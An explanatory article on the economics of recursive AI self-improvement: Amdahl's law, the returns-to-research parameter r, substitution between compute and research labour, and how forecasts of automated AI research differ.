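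Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Every machine could design a better successor without causing an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of something other than intelligence limits research.

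### Amdahl's law

Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, whereas current AI speeds up some research tasks far more than others. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how the slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a ten-week research project ten times as fast. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8 and the other two weeks remain, so the project takes 2.8 weeks, or about 3.6 times less than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other two weeks would remain, so the project could never run more than five times as fast.

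A company can move its staff to the tasks that AI can't do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that if AI did 95% of research tasks, human researchers would put 20 times as much effort into the last 5% as they do today. Amdahl's law gives the same limit, since 1/0.05 is 20.

The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect by assuming that better technology both makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a doubling of technology halved that share from 20% to 10%, the limit would rise from five to ten. Going from 95% to 99% automation would raise it from 20 to 100. The last tasks may be the ones that need research judgement. Anthropic's tests suggest that models were still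 worse at this than researchers overall in spring 2026. If those tasks do come last, progress could speed up only moderately for years and then much more once AI mastered them.

### Returns to software research

Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Eth and Davidson use a simple example to show what determines whether it slows. They assume a fixed set of computers, so all progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and scaffolds.

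At first the computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows toward a halt.

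If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes just over a month. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Economists summarise this in a number called r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software counts as doubled if the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or if the researchers improve by an equivalent amount. For one doubling of software, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers share it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling,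 is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones follow this pattern:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 122 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 74 days |

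Even at r = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing down, AI would make software 32 times as good (five doublings) in about ten months. Eth and Davidson think this gain is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefit from more and better hardware. So an r below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress could still be very fast in the first year.

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about nine months, which is physically impossible. Signals take time to cross a chip, and any computer can run only a finite number of different programs, so r would have to fall eventually. Nobody knows how much AI could improve before that happened. The formula also assumes that ten AI researchers do as much in a month as one does in ten months. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work, which would bring all the rows of the table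 closer to steady growth.

### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson compare past improvements in software with the growth in research effort, and conclude that r is probably above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. At the top, it would take about 60% as long. One reader worried that the paper's formal presentation could lead people to mistake crude estimates for evidence that narrows the forecast. The warning is fair, since the range includes both progress that soon slows and an extreme explosion.

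In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, take the results to mean that r could be above 1, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate r. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of their efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level. They assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so r is 1, on the border between fizzle and explosion.

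Other values are just as defensible. The estimates of efficiency growth that they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development. The lowest estimate for pretraining at the largest scale is 2.5-fold a year. If research effort still triples each year, r would be about 0.8 at 2.5-fold growth and 2.1 at tenfold growth. But research effort may now be growing much faster than it did when people did nearly all the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

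### Can research labour replace compute?

Past estimates of r come from years when AI companies were adding both researchers and compute. An intelligence explosion on a fixed set of computers would add only researchers, so whether it could happen depends on how well research labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu describe research effort F with the equation

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

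where K is the compute for research, L is labour by people or AI, γ is the weight of compute and σ is the ease of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the equation becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, and that labour grows while compute stays the same:

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
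|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The first row follows the same formula as Amdahl's law when half the work speeds up. With σ below 1, a million AI researchers would soon have to wait for experiments to finish. An explosion could then happen only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find, even with no extra research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, partly because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

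To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when chips become cheap relative to wages, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the latest models. The companies' models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of these experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

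Neither result is reliable. Both rest on only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second estimate depends on. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same computers. But Whitfill and Wu note that more efficient algorithms also increase what the company can do in its largest training run. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that run, the number a company can run doesn't change. So they disagree largely about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

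Some algorithms may also help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If AI found excellent algorithms that needed a hundred times more training compute, a company with a fixed amount of compute would gain little from them. But researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing, and might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

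In reality, compute is growing. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock has doubled every seven months since 2022. Revenue from AI can also pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The result shows that modest automation in other sectors could matter a great deal, but it depends on the trends used to set up the simulation.

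### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress in AI capabilities speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as infinite capabilities in a finite time, and it doesn't require AI to do all the research.

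In their calculation, if r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to double research effort to keep the pace of progress from falling. Past data suggest that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, if better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra training compute. For 4.5 points to double research effort, each point has to increase it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

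The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

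The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the staff estimates were likely inflated and describe only people's own work, which is one part of research effort. If labour and compute mattered equally, a fourfold increase in labour would only double research effort, or add about 4% per point.

An average can also hide a trend. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the latest point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, because it falls to about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it can't show whether AI companies are now above the threshold.

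METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, in which the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. If every improvement led to 0.8 further improvements of the same size, one improvement would eventually lead to a total of five, including the first, and the process would stop. If the number were above 1, the effects would keep growing. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because research was already very productive. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

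An acceleration that sustains itself at first may later stop. If the code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. AI might also get much better at tasks that a program can score, including many in AI research, but not at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

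Whitfill and Cunningham discuss these possibilities in a 2026 note for METR, where both work. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of self-building AI differ by decades, but they also concern different events. OpenAI has a target, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 while warning that the company might completely fail to meet it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities in his newsletter in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly revises its forecasts, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *A simpler AI timelines model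 predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR tries to forecast with far fewer assumptions than the AI Futures Project uses.

Two surveys covered larger groups. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) about the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

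| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Jack Clark | AI that can train a more powerful successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (median) |
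| Simpler model, METR | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| METR's 2025 survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast as before | By 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), if it happens before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of 2026 and April. The AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again in August.

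The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is only about 40%, so AGI becomes more likely than not some years later. The superforecasters' median date, under the same assumption, was 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

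### Where the forecasters disagree

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ largely because they define the event differently. The event Kokotajlo forecasts concerns only software engineering, so it could happen while people still decide which experiments to run. The one the Forecasting Research Institute asks about requires AI to outperform excellent lawyers, accountants and managers as well as AI researchers. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050.

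Even a single forecast can be ambiguous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Clark predicted that an AI model would fully train its successor, while Cunningham and colleagues quote him as predicting a system that "could" build one. A company might have such a system and still keep people in charge, for safety or because the law required it.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which adds to the confusion. According to METR's note, some use it for any feedback from AI models to better models, which AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini already provided in 2025. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that writers on the subject have coined many terms that no one else adopted.

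Definitions explain much less of the gap between Clark's forecast and that of METR's simpler model, since both concern nearly complete automation of AI research. Clark thinks this is more likely than not by the end of 2028, while the model gives about 2032. METR's model has 8 parameters and the AI Futures Project's has 33. One of those 33 determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing it can move the date for automated software engineering from 2028 to 2049. The disagreement is about how to extend a trend, and a few more years of data should narrow it.

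Sceptics tend to doubt either the evidence about AI's abilities or the supply of compute. Ramez Naam, who doubts the evidence, found much slower progress on OpenAI's real research tasks than time horizons predict. If he is right, forecasts based on benchmarks put full automation too early, whatever the value of r.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that many recent gains came from using more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer, and that continuing to do so becomes very expensive. Politics could further slow the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

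Beliefs about r mostly affect forecasts of what happens after AI can do all the research. Two people could agree that this will happen in 2030, but one who puts r at 0.7 would expect a year of fast progress and then a slowdown, while one who puts it at 3 would expect AI to improve vastly within months. If labour can't replace compute, even a high r might not lead to an explosion.

In remarks quoted by ForkLog, Clark said that if AI can't build its own successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some deficiency that only human invention can fix. Researchers could gather evidence on the dispute over compute sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice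 the compute, or both.
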